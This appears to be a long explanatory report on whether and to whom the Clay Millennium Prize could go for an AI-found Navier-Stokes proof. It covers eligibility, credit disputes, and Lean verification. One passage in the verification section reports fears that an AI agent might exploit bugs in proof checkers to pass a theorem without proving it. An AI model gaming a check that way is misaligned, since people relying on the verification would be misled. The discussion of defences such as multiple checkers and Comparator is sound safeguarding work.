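A company has a much better case for receiving the prize than an AI system, because it can own money and counts as a "person" under Delaware's definition. That definition applies to the state's statutes, and a court would not automatically apply it to a private foundation's prize rules, but it does reflect how lawyers normally use the word.

Two other details weakly suggest that "person" in the rules can include a company. The rules use the term "disqualified person", which covers some companies under Section 4946. The paragraph on lawsuits also has a person seeking a prize submit to the courts "for itself and its property", wording that fits a company. But the institute took the definition of "disqualified person" whole from tax law, and contracts often use "itself" for any party, human or not.

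The best textual argument against a company receiving the prize is again the word "heirs", since a company that ceases to exist has successors instead. Whoever drafted section 8(a) was evidently thinking of mathematicians who might die during the institute's slow decision process. But the provision only allows payment to heirs where there are any, and does not require that every solver be able to have them. It also mentions heirs only for a divided prize, though surely the institute did not mean to deny the money to the family of a mathematician who solved a problem alone. Because the provision has gaps like this, readers should not give its exact wording too much weight.

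A prize for OpenAI therefore seems possible under the rules as written, though the people who wrote them probably never considered the case. One practical advantage is that the institute could honour the author on record without investigating what each employee did, because the paper's by-line contains only the company's name. If the institute worried about enriching a wealthy company, it could perhaps require OpenAI to spend the money on mathematics, since section 3(c) lets it decide "under what conditions" to award a prize.

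But awarding the prize to OpenAI would show very little about who achieved what. The company includes the people who ran the project, those who built the model, and many others who worked on neither. The only winner so far is an individual, and the institute would need a good reason to honour a company instead, especially one that has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

### Whether the researchers count as solvers

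OpenAI's researchers are clearly persons, and none of them is ineligible merely for working there. The harder question is whether they solved the problem.

Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared the team's role to that of "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups" and carrying bits of information between them, The Straits Times reported. Even this modest description may overstate the human share, because the team used Codex to select the ideas. Brown's admission that nobody expected a solution doesn't help the researchers' case either, because a mathematician who solves a problem usually has at least an idea of how the proof might go.

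There is also a case for crediting the researchers. Without their decision to concentrate on Navier-Stokes and the ideas they passed along, the agents might not have found the proof when they did. As the European Mathematical Society noted, the paper acknowledges a human part in the work. The researchers or their colleagues also built the system that did the rest.

Building a system that proves a theorem is a great engineering achievement, but the prize is for a mathematical solution. If an outsider typed the question into a laboratory's model and received a proof, few people would give a mathematics prize to either the outsider or the laboratory's engineers. OpenAI's team did more than type in a question, but it left the mathematics to the agents. The researchers are therefore weak candidates as solvers, although they most clearly meet any requirement that a recipient be a person.

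Since the rules no longer require a major personal contribution, the institute could take a looser view of who counts as a solver. It could then divide the prize among any number of people, because section 8(a) sets no maximum and does not require equal shares.

The institute would first have to find out who at OpenAI chose the targets, wrote the prompts and trained the model. Section 7 of the prize rules lets it investigate further after its special advisory committee reports, but the rules give it no power to make a company hand over records. If OpenAI preferred to keep the credit collective, the institute would have little evidence beyond what employees had told reporters.

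### If nobody receives it

"No Prize" is the first outcome listed in section 8(a), and it is a realistic one for this proof. Under section 8(c), the institute may choose it when it cannot decide who should be credited with a solution or whether an award is appropriate. Both could apply here, because the system that did most of the mathematics cannot receive money, OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, and its employees described their own role modestly.

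Such a decision would not cast doubt on the theorem, but the public might think it did because the institute keeps its reasons confidential. The institute could avoid this misunderstanding by announcing that the problem is solved and that it has found no suitable recipient. The rules neither provide for such an announcement nor forbid it, and they do not specify what should happen to the $1 million that section 2 allocates to the problem.

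The other way to avoid an award with no recipient would be to give the prize to people outside OpenAI whose earlier work the proof relies on. Section 8(b) lets the institute add such people to an award, but giving the prize only to them would be hard to justify under that wording.

### What the institute has said about recipients

Martin Bridson, the institute's president, has commented on AI and the prizes, but in connection with the Riemann hypothesis. He told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, as quoted by Forshaw (2026) in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The Korean newspaper 부산일보 reported the same interview in *AI가 푼 리만 가설, 상금 13억 원 누가 받나* (2026) ("Who gets the 1.3 billion won prize for the Riemann hypothesis AI solved?"). In that version, Bridson said the institute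 was still discussing who would receive the prize.

Neither report quotes him on whether an AI system or a company could win. He did tell the BBC that, in purely intellectual terms, there is practically nothing left that only humans can do. He does not seem inclined to play down what the AI systems did, but whether they are eligible for the prize is a separate question.

The Riemann case is also easier in that Alpöge put his name to the proof and, by his own account in Daily Baltic, proposed the initial strategy and worked with the AI for about six weeks. If the institute gave him the prize, that would establish that a person can win with a proof found largely by AI, but it would not settle what to do when no person has come forward as the solver.

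In its statement of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged that it had devised the rules when computers and formal verification were far less developed. It said the principles behind the rules were correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Both principles concern the proof and are no help in choosing who should receive the prize.

The institute could use section 3(a) to define "person" and "solver" well before any Navier-Stokes award is possible. It would do better to settle the definitions before it has a particular winner in mind.

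## Credit for earlier and concurrent work

Other mathematicians may deserve part of the credit for OpenAI's proof. Under section 8(b) of its rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute gives "special attention" to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior to the solution under consideration". If it does, the institute may mention the earlier work in the prize citation, recommend including its author in the award, or both.

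Two pairs of mathematicians have the best claims to credit. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years developing a way to make fluid equations blow up under an outside force. Córdoba works at Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Martínez-Zoroa at CUNEF University. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge extended that work with the help of AI and posted their results the night before OpenAI's release.

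### The tests in section 8(b)

The earlier work has to be crucial, published and prior, and the rules define none of these words.

"Crucially" could mean that the solver would not have found the proof without the earlier insight, or that the insight is an essential part of the finished proof. Anyone who understands the paper can judge whether the insight is essential to the proof. Judging whether the agents would have found the proof without it requires records of what they read and what their model was trained on, which only OpenAI has.

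"Published" probably has a broader meaning in section 8(b) than in section 6, which requires a Qualifying Outlet for the solution itself. Section 8(b) has no such requirement, and mathematicians routinely build on preprints, so a paper on a public server should count. A private draft or a chatbot session would not.

Whether a paper counts as "prior" depends on which date is used for OpenAI's solution. The agents found the proof on 5 September, the Lean check finished on 6 September, and OpenAI released the result on 8 September. Journal publication would add a fourth date. The choice doesn't affect papers from 2023 or 2024, but it determines whether the paper Buckmaster and Alpöge posted on 7 September is prior.

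### How a cascade of layers makes a fluid blow up

Martínez-Zoroa pioneered the method in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. Most specialists were using computers to look for singularities, Quanta Magazine reported, but these two worked analytically. One of their co-authors, Laín-Sanclemente (2026), in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, explained the steps:

1. The outside force starts a small layer of finely rippled motion in the fluid.
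2. A larger layer, already present, deforms the small one and makes it grow.
3. The force starts an even smaller and finer layer, and the previous one makes it grow in turn.
4. The process repeats faster and faster, so infinitely many layers appear within a finite time.

Suppose the nth layer has a speed of 10⁻ⁿ and 10²ⁿ ripples per unit of length. The speeds add up to only 1/9, but the steepness of a layer is roughly its speed times its number of ripples per unit of length, which gives 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without limit. The fluid's speed stays finite while its velocity changes more and more abruptly from point to point, which is enough for a singularity in the Euler equations.

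Inside a tiny layer, the velocity of the flow from the larger layers varies approximately linearly with position. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa also shape each layer so that its effect on itself nearly vanishes. These approximations reduce the problem to an infinite list of ordinary differential equations for how each layer moves, deforms and grows. The outside force absorbs the errors from the approximations.

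Even if each of those errors is smooth, together they can make the force rough because they occur on finer and finer scales. Laín-Sanclemente describes adding sublayers that cancel the roughest parts of the force. If the number of sublayers keeps increasing as the singularity approaches, the force can become smooth.

### What Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published

*Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (2023) proved that a frictionless fluid can blow up under a rough force. The force had one derivative and, in a technical sense, slightly less than half of another, whereas Statement C requires a force with derivatives of every order.

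Ten months later, they and the mathematician Fan Zheng added some friction in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations* (2024). "Hypodissipative" means that the friction is weaker than in the true Navier-Stokes equations. It damps a ripple of frequency k at a rate proportional to k²ᵅ, with α below 1, instead of k². According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (Zheng, 2026), the proof works when α is small enough.

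For fine ripples at frequency k = 1,000, k² is 1,000,000, but with α = 0.05, k²ᵅ is only about 2. A cascade needs finer and finer ripples, which ordinary viscosity damps most.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also worked on smoothing the force. In October 2024 they released a proof of blow-up for the equations of a fluid seeping through a porous material. They used approximations of increasing order to keep every spatial derivative of the source term bounded, as OpenAI explains in its Euler paper. So the idea of removing the roughness step by step was public almost two years before OpenAI's proof, though for simpler equations.

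The table lists their most relevant papers. The publication details come from the reference lists of *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* and Laín-Sanclemente's notes.

| Result | First public version | Refereed journal | What it lacked for statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler blow-up with no force, from a starting flow that is rough at one point (with Zheng) | By September 2023 | *Annals of PDE*, 2025 | Viscosity and a smooth starting flow |
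| Euler blow-up with a rough force | September 2023 | None by November 2026 | Viscosity and a smooth force |
| Blow-up with weakened viscosity and a rough force (with Zheng) | July 2024 | *Archive for Rational Mechanics and Analysis*, 2026 | Full viscosity and a smooth force |
| Blow-up in a two-dimensional porous medium, with a source smooth in space | October 2024 | None by November 2026 | The Navier-Stokes equations themselves |

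All four papers clearly count as published and prior, but whether they were crucial is harder to judge. Two obstacles remained, a smooth force and full viscosity, and Quanta Magazine described only the first. OpenAI's agents overcame the second with a different kind of flow.

### How much of this is in OpenAI's proof

OpenAI apparently added three works by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng to the references of its Navier-Stokes paper within two days of the release. One version of the paper lacks them, but the European Mathematical Society cites them as part of its reference list. An October version of OpenAI's Euler paper gives these mathematicians more credit, stating their results precisely and acknowledging that they "also use a vorticity layer to amplify a more localized layer".

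Comparing the constructions is a better way to judge whether one paper depends on another than checking references, since authors cite unnecessary work and overlook work they relied on.

| | The layer cascade | OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes infinite | The steepness of the velocity | The speed itself |
| What drives the blow-up | Each layer makes a smaller one grow | One vortex contracts, becoming thinner and faster |
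| What the fine ripples do | They form the singularity | They carry momentum, which cancels the part of the force that would become infinite |
| What the outside force does | It starts each layer and absorbs errors | It starts each pulse and supplies a smooth remainder |
| How the force becomes smooth | Sublayers cancel its roughest parts | Repeated corrections cancel its singular parts |

In both cases, a tiny force starts ripples, the fluid amplifies them, and a series of corrections cleans up the force, but the blow-up has a different source. In OpenAI's proof, each pulse dies away once viscosity overtakes its growth. No pulse has to feed the next one, so the damping of fine ripples does not stop the blow-up.

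Laín-Sanclemente names self-similar flows and layer cascades as the two main ways to prove blow-up, and lists OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper among the cascades. But OpenAI calls the leading profile of its vortex self-similar, and Lei and Ren describe the main flow as approximately self-similar. The proof is probably best seen as a hybrid, with a self-similar vortex at the centre and pulses on finer and finer scales around it.

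Leading mathematicians immediately gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa much of the credit. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, according to Quanta Magazine. The European Mathematical Society wrote that the solution "does not come out of a vacuum" and follows a strategy closely related to the one the pair had suggested with Zheng. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credited the pair with developing the approach the AI used, "which is called 'forcing'". That is misleading, because statement C has always allowed an outside force, and the pair found a way to exploit one.

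All these reactions came within two days of the release, when hardly anyone had studied the paper. "Closely related" is a weaker claim than "depends crucially". There is also an indirect connection, because OpenAI gave its Navier-Stokes agents the Euler proof, which builds up its flow layer by layer. The agents could search a stored copy of the internet, so they could very likely have read the earlier papers, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they did. The agents' 2.7 million messages might show this, but OpenAI did not release them with the proof.

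The layered method was probably important in finding the proof, but it is less clearly essential to the finished argument. On strictly technical grounds, other people could also claim credit. OpenAI notes in its paper that Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi had already made central use of oscillations to supply a prescribed stress, which is what the pulses do. The institute has to limit whom it credits, or the list would grow to include much of the field.

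Mentioning Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng in the citation would be fair. Fefferman and Buckmaster singled out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but Zheng belongs there too because he co-wrote the paper on weakened viscosity, which is the closest of the four papers to the official problem. A share of the prize money is harder to justify on precedent, because the institute gave none to Richard Hamilton, even though Perelman's proof depended on his equation.

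### What Buckmaster and Alpöge proved

Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster announced three results with Alpöge, each showing blow-up under a smooth force. They concern flow in porous media, the Boussinesq equations (which describe fluids with small differences in density) and the three-dimensional Euler equations. Buckmaster said the pair obtained the Boussinesq and Euler proofs on 15 August and verified them in Lean on 22 August. He credited the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

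He also said they believed they had a proof for Navier-Stokes with weakened viscosity, which they held back because the Lean check had not finished. None of this solved the official problem. Tao wrote that the two had not quite reached a Navier-Stokes singularity, although specialists now widely expected one with a smooth force.

OpenAI recognised the pair's priority only for the forced Euler result, not for the unforced one that its own agents had proved. Quanta Magazine reported that the company had ceded priority for "the 3D Euler result", which readers could easily have taken to include the unforced theorem.

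They posted their work about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its proof but two days after the agents had found it, so whether the work was "published prior" to OpenAI's solution depends on which date counts. The rules define a Proposed Solution as a complete mathematical solution, and by that definition OpenAI's existed on 5 September. But the public record would be a simpler test, because outsiders cannot easily check when someone privately finished a proof.

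Section 8(b) requires dependence, which in most circumstances excludes the forced Euler result. A proof finished on 5 September cannot depend on a paper posted on 7 September unless the paper's ideas had reached OpenAI earlier by another route. If someone showed that they had, and the institute counted from the release date, section 8(b) could cover the result. The priority question therefore depends on the dispute about access.

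If the institute instead considered Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof for unforced Navier-Stokes as a separate Proposed Solution, OpenAI's September proof would be the earlier work.

### The dispute over timing and Codex

OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour that prompted its effort of 1 September was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to say that he and Alpöge would soon post some work. He says the mathematician replied the same day, asking for details to avoid competing and offering computing power.

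They spoke on 6 September, when Buckmaster learned that OpenAI had a proof with a smooth force. He considered this a warning sign, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. But OpenAI could have taken it without a tip. By its own account, it had assigned all four official statements to separate groups of agents, and two of those statements allow a force.

Buckmaster also says OpenAI first told him that it had simply given the model the problem statement. During the conversation he learned that a whole team had tried several approaches, beginning with easier problems. The account OpenAI published two days later matches this fuller version, but the first version understandably made him suspicious.

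He was also concerned about the coding tool Codex, because he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into it throughout the project. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he asked whether OpenAI's model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. He wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

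OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it became public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

OpenAI made a firmer but narrower claim the next evening. It told The New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training, and called such influence "impossible", Smithsonian Magazine reported. Unlike the earlier statement, which concerned both mathematicians and set no time limit, this one covers only Buckmaster's prompts since early July, a period that includes the August breakthrough.

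The dates alone cannot settle whether the pair's work influenced the model, because OpenAI started training it on 28 August, after the pair had their proofs. The company's general policy doesn't help much either. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and users of personal accounts can opt out, according to Axios. Buckmaster said he paid for the tools from his research funds, but that does not show what kind of account he had. If OpenAI has records that show the influence was impossible, the best way to end the argument would be to publish them or let an outside expert examine them.

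Buckmaster says he was offered the chance to write up the Navier-Stokes proof without Alpöge, and alleges that Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out. He says he declined this offer and another, under which he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would release its Navier-Stokes proof a day later. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck allegedly replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

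OpenAI says that in the same contacts it offered a joint announcement, with access to its prompts and later to the proof. According to Scientific American, Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". Neither that article nor the Axios article quotes an answer from him on authorship, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention it.

According to Buckmaster, OpenAI also offered, if it released its proof after theirs, to say that he and Alpöge deserved the Millennium Prize. The offer is weaker evidence of a debt to their work because OpenAI says it contacted them believing they had already solved Navier-Stokes, and learned in the conversation that they had not.

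### The unreleased Euler proof

In *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, released in November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) proved blow-up for Euler without a force and described the history of their work. They say that before OpenAI released its Euler paper, Alpöge and Buckmaster had finished a second proof of the forced result, which they never published. That proof used the same mechanism as OpenAI's paper and the same equations for how a wave grows.

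The mechanism relies on waves that Alex Craik and William Criminale had described decades earlier. They add a wave to a flow whose velocity varies linearly with position:

u = Dx + a F(k·x), with a·k = 0

Here D contains the velocity gradients of the background flow, k gives the direction and frequency of the wave, a gives the size and direction of its velocity, and F is its shape. The condition a·k = 0 means that fluid in the wave moves at right angles to the direction in which the wave varies, so the wave does not distort itself, although the background flow can still make it grow.

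In a simple case, the previous wave contributes a shear of strength σ and the older flow contributes a weaker coupling ν. A new wave then starts to grow at the rate √(2ν(σ − ν)). With ν = 1 and σ = 51, the rate is 10, so the wave's strength multiplies by about 2.7 in 0.1 units of time. Once the wave is strong enough, its shear amplifies the next one.

After seeing Alpöge and Buckmaster's released work, Sam Altman defended OpenAI by writing that "the approaches appear to be different", and Bubeck said OpenAI had solved Euler by totally different means. Both remarks fit the Euler proof that the pair released, which uses a swirling flow symmetric about an axis, but not the unreleased one.

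The resemblance is not enough to show that OpenAI's model learned from their drafts. Craik and Criminale's waves were already published, and OpenAI's Euler paper cites them along with a published proposal to stack such waves. Two teams using powerful AI models on the same literature could have found the same approach. The date of the unreleased proof also rests on its authors' word.

The unreleased proof does not count under section 8(b) because nobody published it. The rule protects people whose ideas a solver could read, so it offers no remedy to anyone who fears that a solver benefited from private work.

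### If the institute cannot decide

By early December 2026 neither side had announced a settlement, and no outside investigator had reported on OpenAI's training data. In November Alpöge and colleagues were still referring readers to Buckmaster's September account. The quarrel had also become part of a wider complaint about AI companies. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, published on a small news site, reports that 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter on 11 September criticising the companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding.

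The European Mathematical Society left the questions of authorship and credit open. It noted the progress that Alpöge and Buckmaster had made and added that their work, too, relied on decades of research by others. It also described OpenAI's exclusive access to the model that found the proof as "a major problem". This affects attribution as well as fairness, because outsiders cannot test what the model had learned.

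The institute could cite the dispute over Codex as a reason to award nothing under section 8(c), which covers solutions whose attribution it cannot decide. It cannot compel OpenAI to open its records, but it probably does not need them to decide who proved statement C. Even if Alpöge and Buckmaster's drafts had helped train the model, the results Buckmaster described did not include blow-up with full viscosity. OpenAI's agents would still have proved that part, and the pair would have a claim as contributors.

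The missing records matter more for deciding whether to include the two in an award. If the institute refused a prize because of the missing records and OpenAI later let others inspect its training data or the agents' messages, that evidence could count as new information and start the further two-year wait under section 8(c).

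## What computer-checked AI proofs mean for the institute's process

When the institute revised its rules in 2018, mathematicians usually spent years reading a long proof, and came to both trust and understand it that way. A computer checked OpenAI's proof in less than a day, but a readable account wasn't ready until November. The institute now has to decide how much a computer check counts before mathematicians understand the proof.

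### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean proof consists of definitions, a statement and an argument, all written as code. Lean expands the argument into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones or from an axiom. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

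Proofs in Lean normally rest on three axioms, which mathematicians also use in ordinary work, mostly without noticing:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound`: one can treat related objects as equal, in the way that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.

A programmer can add axioms to Lean's standard ones. Someone could declare as an axiom that a fluid blows up, then prove the theorem in one line, and Lean's kernel would accept the proof. This is easy to catch because Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem.

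It is harder to check that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians care about. On 12 November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report. Nine days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four for Levent Alpöge's proof. The table applies the same questions to OpenAI's proof.

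| Question | Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib | Experts have to compare the Lean definitions with Fefferman's statements C and D |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Anyone can download the code and compile it |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement | Comparator can match the theorem to a separate file |
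| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it | The same kinds of program can check it |

OpenAI's repository recommends a tool called Comparator. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it needs two files. The challenge file contains the statement with a gap where the proof should be, and the solution file contains the same statement with a proof. Comparator builds each file in a sealed-off part of the computer so that hostile code in the solution cannot rewrite the challenge. It then checks that every definition the statement depends on is identical in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

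Comparing definitions matters because a solver could keep the wording of a theorem but change what the words mean. If the solution file defined "smooth" as merely continuous, it would state a different theorem in the same words.

Comparator does not check the challenge file itself. The *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository includes its own challenges, so an outsider should read them, or write new ones, before relying on the result.

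### Matching the code to the official description

One missing condition could make the Lean version of statement C easy to prove. Suppose it left out the requirement that the force be smooth. A solver could take a flow whose speed becomes infinite at time 1, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over the force. The force would become infinite too, but the faulty statement would allow that. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would have no bearing on the Millennium problem.

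Mistakes in formal statements are easy to make. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes an independent collection of Lean statements of all seven problems, and records several errors that reviewers found in it during 2026:

- In the P versus NP file, a faulty definition put every decision problem into NP. P ≠ NP would then have followed from the well-known fact that some problems are beyond any computer.
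- In the Hodge file, none of the shapes had any points, so the conjecture was true for the empty reason that it was about nothing. Buzzard contributed the proof of this.
- In the Yang-Mills file, a toy model in two dimensions could satisfy the existence statement. The real problem is about four.
- The Navier-Stokes file included a combined statement that at least one of A to D is true, which anyone can prove without knowing about fluids, because a failure of A would itself prove C. The maintainers removed the combined statement in June, put it back in July and removed it again in September.

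OpenAI's repository avoids the last of these traps because it proves C and D themselves.

An error of this kind had already come up in a supposed solution. In January 2026, Lean users discussed a person who claimed to have used what seems to be an earlier version of this collection for a Navier-Stokes proof. One of them, Tomas Skrivan, remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated with many problems, and thought its Navier-Stokes statement was wrong (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026).

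For OpenAI's proof, a specialist in fluid equations would compare the Lean definitions with Fefferman's text. They would check the conditions on viscosity, the starting flow and the force, and confirm that the theorem rules out every smooth solution with bounded energy. For statement C, the summary in *NavierStokesAndEuler* mentions a smooth starting flow and a smooth force but not that both must die away at great distances, so a reader has to look in the code for this condition, which OpenAI's flow can easily meet.

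Reading the statement and its definitions is manageable even though the proof is enormous. One participant in the Zulip Chat Archive worried about subtle tricks in long AI-written proofs and wanted tools that would leave people only that small piece of code to read.

A stronger test would be to prove in Lean that OpenAI's theorem implies statement C in the independent collection. The kernel would then check the link between the two groups' versions. Both groups could still make the same mistake, but that is much less likely. The collection still lists Navier-Stokes as "Open", so its maintainers do not seem to have added such a proof.

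### Whether the checkers could be wrong

Lean's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people discovered a number of them in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some feared that an AI agent with a hard theorem to prove would exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

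The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different people, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. He also wrote a new one, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it works correctly. He had just finished it when Alpöge released his proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows how quickly such checks can now run. On the day of the release, Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules of Alpöge's code and confirmed that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A checker called nanoda, written in a different programming language from Lean's kernel, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. That would be a concern if his were the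 only report, but dozens of other people compiled the code too.

A mistake in the kernel is therefore unlikely to undermine a proof that has passed several checkers. Publishing a similar table for OpenAI's proof would be useful, because there is still little public record of checks on it.

### The institute's statement of 4 December

The Clay Mathematics Institute devoted much of its December statement to the Riemann hypothesis. It called the announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified" a moment of "enormous historic significance". It predicted that getting from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

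The word "required" is surprising, because the four conditions in section 4 of the rules do not mention understanding. Near the end of its statement, the institute wrote that the principles behind the rules "concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". If it applies this principle strictly, acceptance that rests only on a computer check will not be enough. It may read the rules this way because section 3(a) lets it interpret them.

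The institute conceded that its rules date from before computers and formal verification became so capable, but it wrote that the principles "remain valid" and that the unhurried pace "remains valuable". It announced no change to the rules or review of them, and it did not explain how it would treat a Lean check.

The institute gave Navier-Stokes less attention. It wrote that it was a pleasure to follow the growing understanding of the problem, but referred to "claims" of a solution, whereas it described the Riemann proof as formally verified. The difference may reflect the Lean community's public certificate for the Riemann proof, or just loose drafting. In September the institute had written that Navier-Stokes had "apparently been settled", so it would be a mistake to read the new wording as a retreat.

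Martin Bridson, the institute's president, has left more room for change. On 2 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute linked to an interview with Brady Haran of the mathematics podcast Numberphile, titled "What next for the Millennium Prizes?" Asked about the Riemann prize, Bridson told the BBC that "the conversations are ongoing", as Forshaw reported. The institute seems to consider its principles fixed, but the way it applies them to AI proofs still open to change.

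### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof that people cannot yet explain

The Riemann hypothesis is a test case for whether the institute would reward a theorem that people know to be true but cannot explain. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and an archive of 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November. Forshaw reported that the code would fill 250,000 pages. Reading it at 80 pages a day, 250 days a year, would take twelve and a half years. Two days after the release, KIberblick noted that nobody had yet understood the proof.

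A version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks. At the same number of lines per page, it would fill about 1,100 pages. A team could work through it, but slowly, because Lean code includes every small step and seldom shows which ones matter.

The evidence that the Riemann proof is correct is even stronger than the evidence for OpenAI's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months earlier, so Alpöge could not adjust the statement to suit his argument. OpenAI, by contrast, released its Navier-Stokes proof and the challenge files together.

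Publication will be harder for Alpöge than for OpenAI. OpenAI released about 166 pages of ordinary mathematics, which a journal can send to referees. Alpöge's original release has four pages that a journal could print, plus an archive that the institute might ignore as supplementary material. Some journals publish formal mathematics, including the *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, which published Loeffler and Stoll's paper in its first volume. But such a young journal may lack the worldwide repute that section 6 requires, so the institute might have to relax its conditions.

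The institute may also have to decide what "general acceptance" means for the Riemann proof, a question it can probably avoid for Navier-Stokes. Lei and Ren have turned OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper into an account that specialists can follow, so mathematicians can come to accept that proof as they come to understand it. Those who accept the Riemann proof do so because of the computer checks. Read literally, section 4(c) could make their agreement enough once the proof has been in a journal for two years. If the institute follows its December statement, it will wait for an explanation, and nobody knows how long that will take.

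### Yang-Mills: an incomplete answer

OpenAI's Yang-Mills result raises a different issue: how to treat a partial solution. The official problem asks for a rigorous quantum version of Yang-Mills theory in four-dimensional spacetime and a proof that it has a mass gap. A mass gap is a minimum energy for every state other than empty space. Light has no such minimum, because a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. OpenAI's construction establishes that the theory exists, but not that it has a mass gap.

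Section 5(a) of the rules limits the prize to complete solutions, so the construction cannot win by itself, however thoroughly people check it. In Fefferman's description of the Navier-Stokes problem, a proof of any one of four statements is a complete solution, but the Yang-Mills problem has no such alternatives.

If another mathematician later proved the mass gap for the theory OpenAI constructed, the complete solution would depend crucially on OpenAI's work, and section 8(b) would let the institute include that work's author in the prize. The institute would then face the same questions about companies and AI systems as it does for Navier-Stokes. OpenAI would have no such claim if the mathematician built the theory in an unrelated way.

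Formal verification is also less helpful here. Reservoir marks the Yang-Mills file in the independent collection as incomplete and unsuitable as a target, because its definitions do not connect the quantum theory to Yang-Mills theory or to relativity. A computer could check a proof about those definitions, but experts would still have to judge whether it concerned the right theory.

### Whether the institute should change the rules

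The Clay Mathematics Institute wants to keep both the rules and the pace because of the purpose of the problems. In September it wrote that they are challenges that push mathematicians to develop new structures and methods, not "arbitrary puzzles akin to fiendish crosswords". If the institute chose a problem for what its solution could teach, it has good reason to wait until mathematicians have learned something from the solution.

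Computer-checked results have clearly begun to arrive before good explanations of them, and the delay can be long even when a leading specialist recognises the method. Terence Tao's response to the November proof of unforced blow-up is a mild example, since he found the strategy clear but the paper unfinished.

The institute has no test for understanding, which makes it hard to use as a condition for the prize. Section 7 covers publications, conferences and awards, but a theorem could gain all three even if the people using it don't know why it is true. The condition could also lead the institute to withhold the Riemann prize for many years while nobody doubts the theorem. It would help if the institute said what evidence of understanding it would accept, such as a seminar in which outside specialists present the whole argument.

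A more modest reform would be to count formal verification as meeting the correctness test. The Lean and Mathlib communities have not asked the institute for this, but their certificate shows how it could work. They declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof within a day and gave reasons that anyone can check. Referees would take months or years to check a proof this long and could still miss an error.

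A public Lean proof can also help establish who was first. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, describes Lean as a kind of time stamp for a result before its authors have an explanation ready. In the quarrel over the Euler equations, a dated public file would have been better evidence than either side's recollections.

The main objection is that a certificate only confirms a proof of the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Mathlib had a carefully vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but the Hodge and Yang-Mills files show that not every problem has one. The institute could commission official Lean versions of its problem descriptions and invite people to find faults in them before anyone submits a proof to a journal. Lean users discussed similar files for open problems in the Zulip Chat Archive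 (2025), with a warning that the formal statement itself could be wrong.

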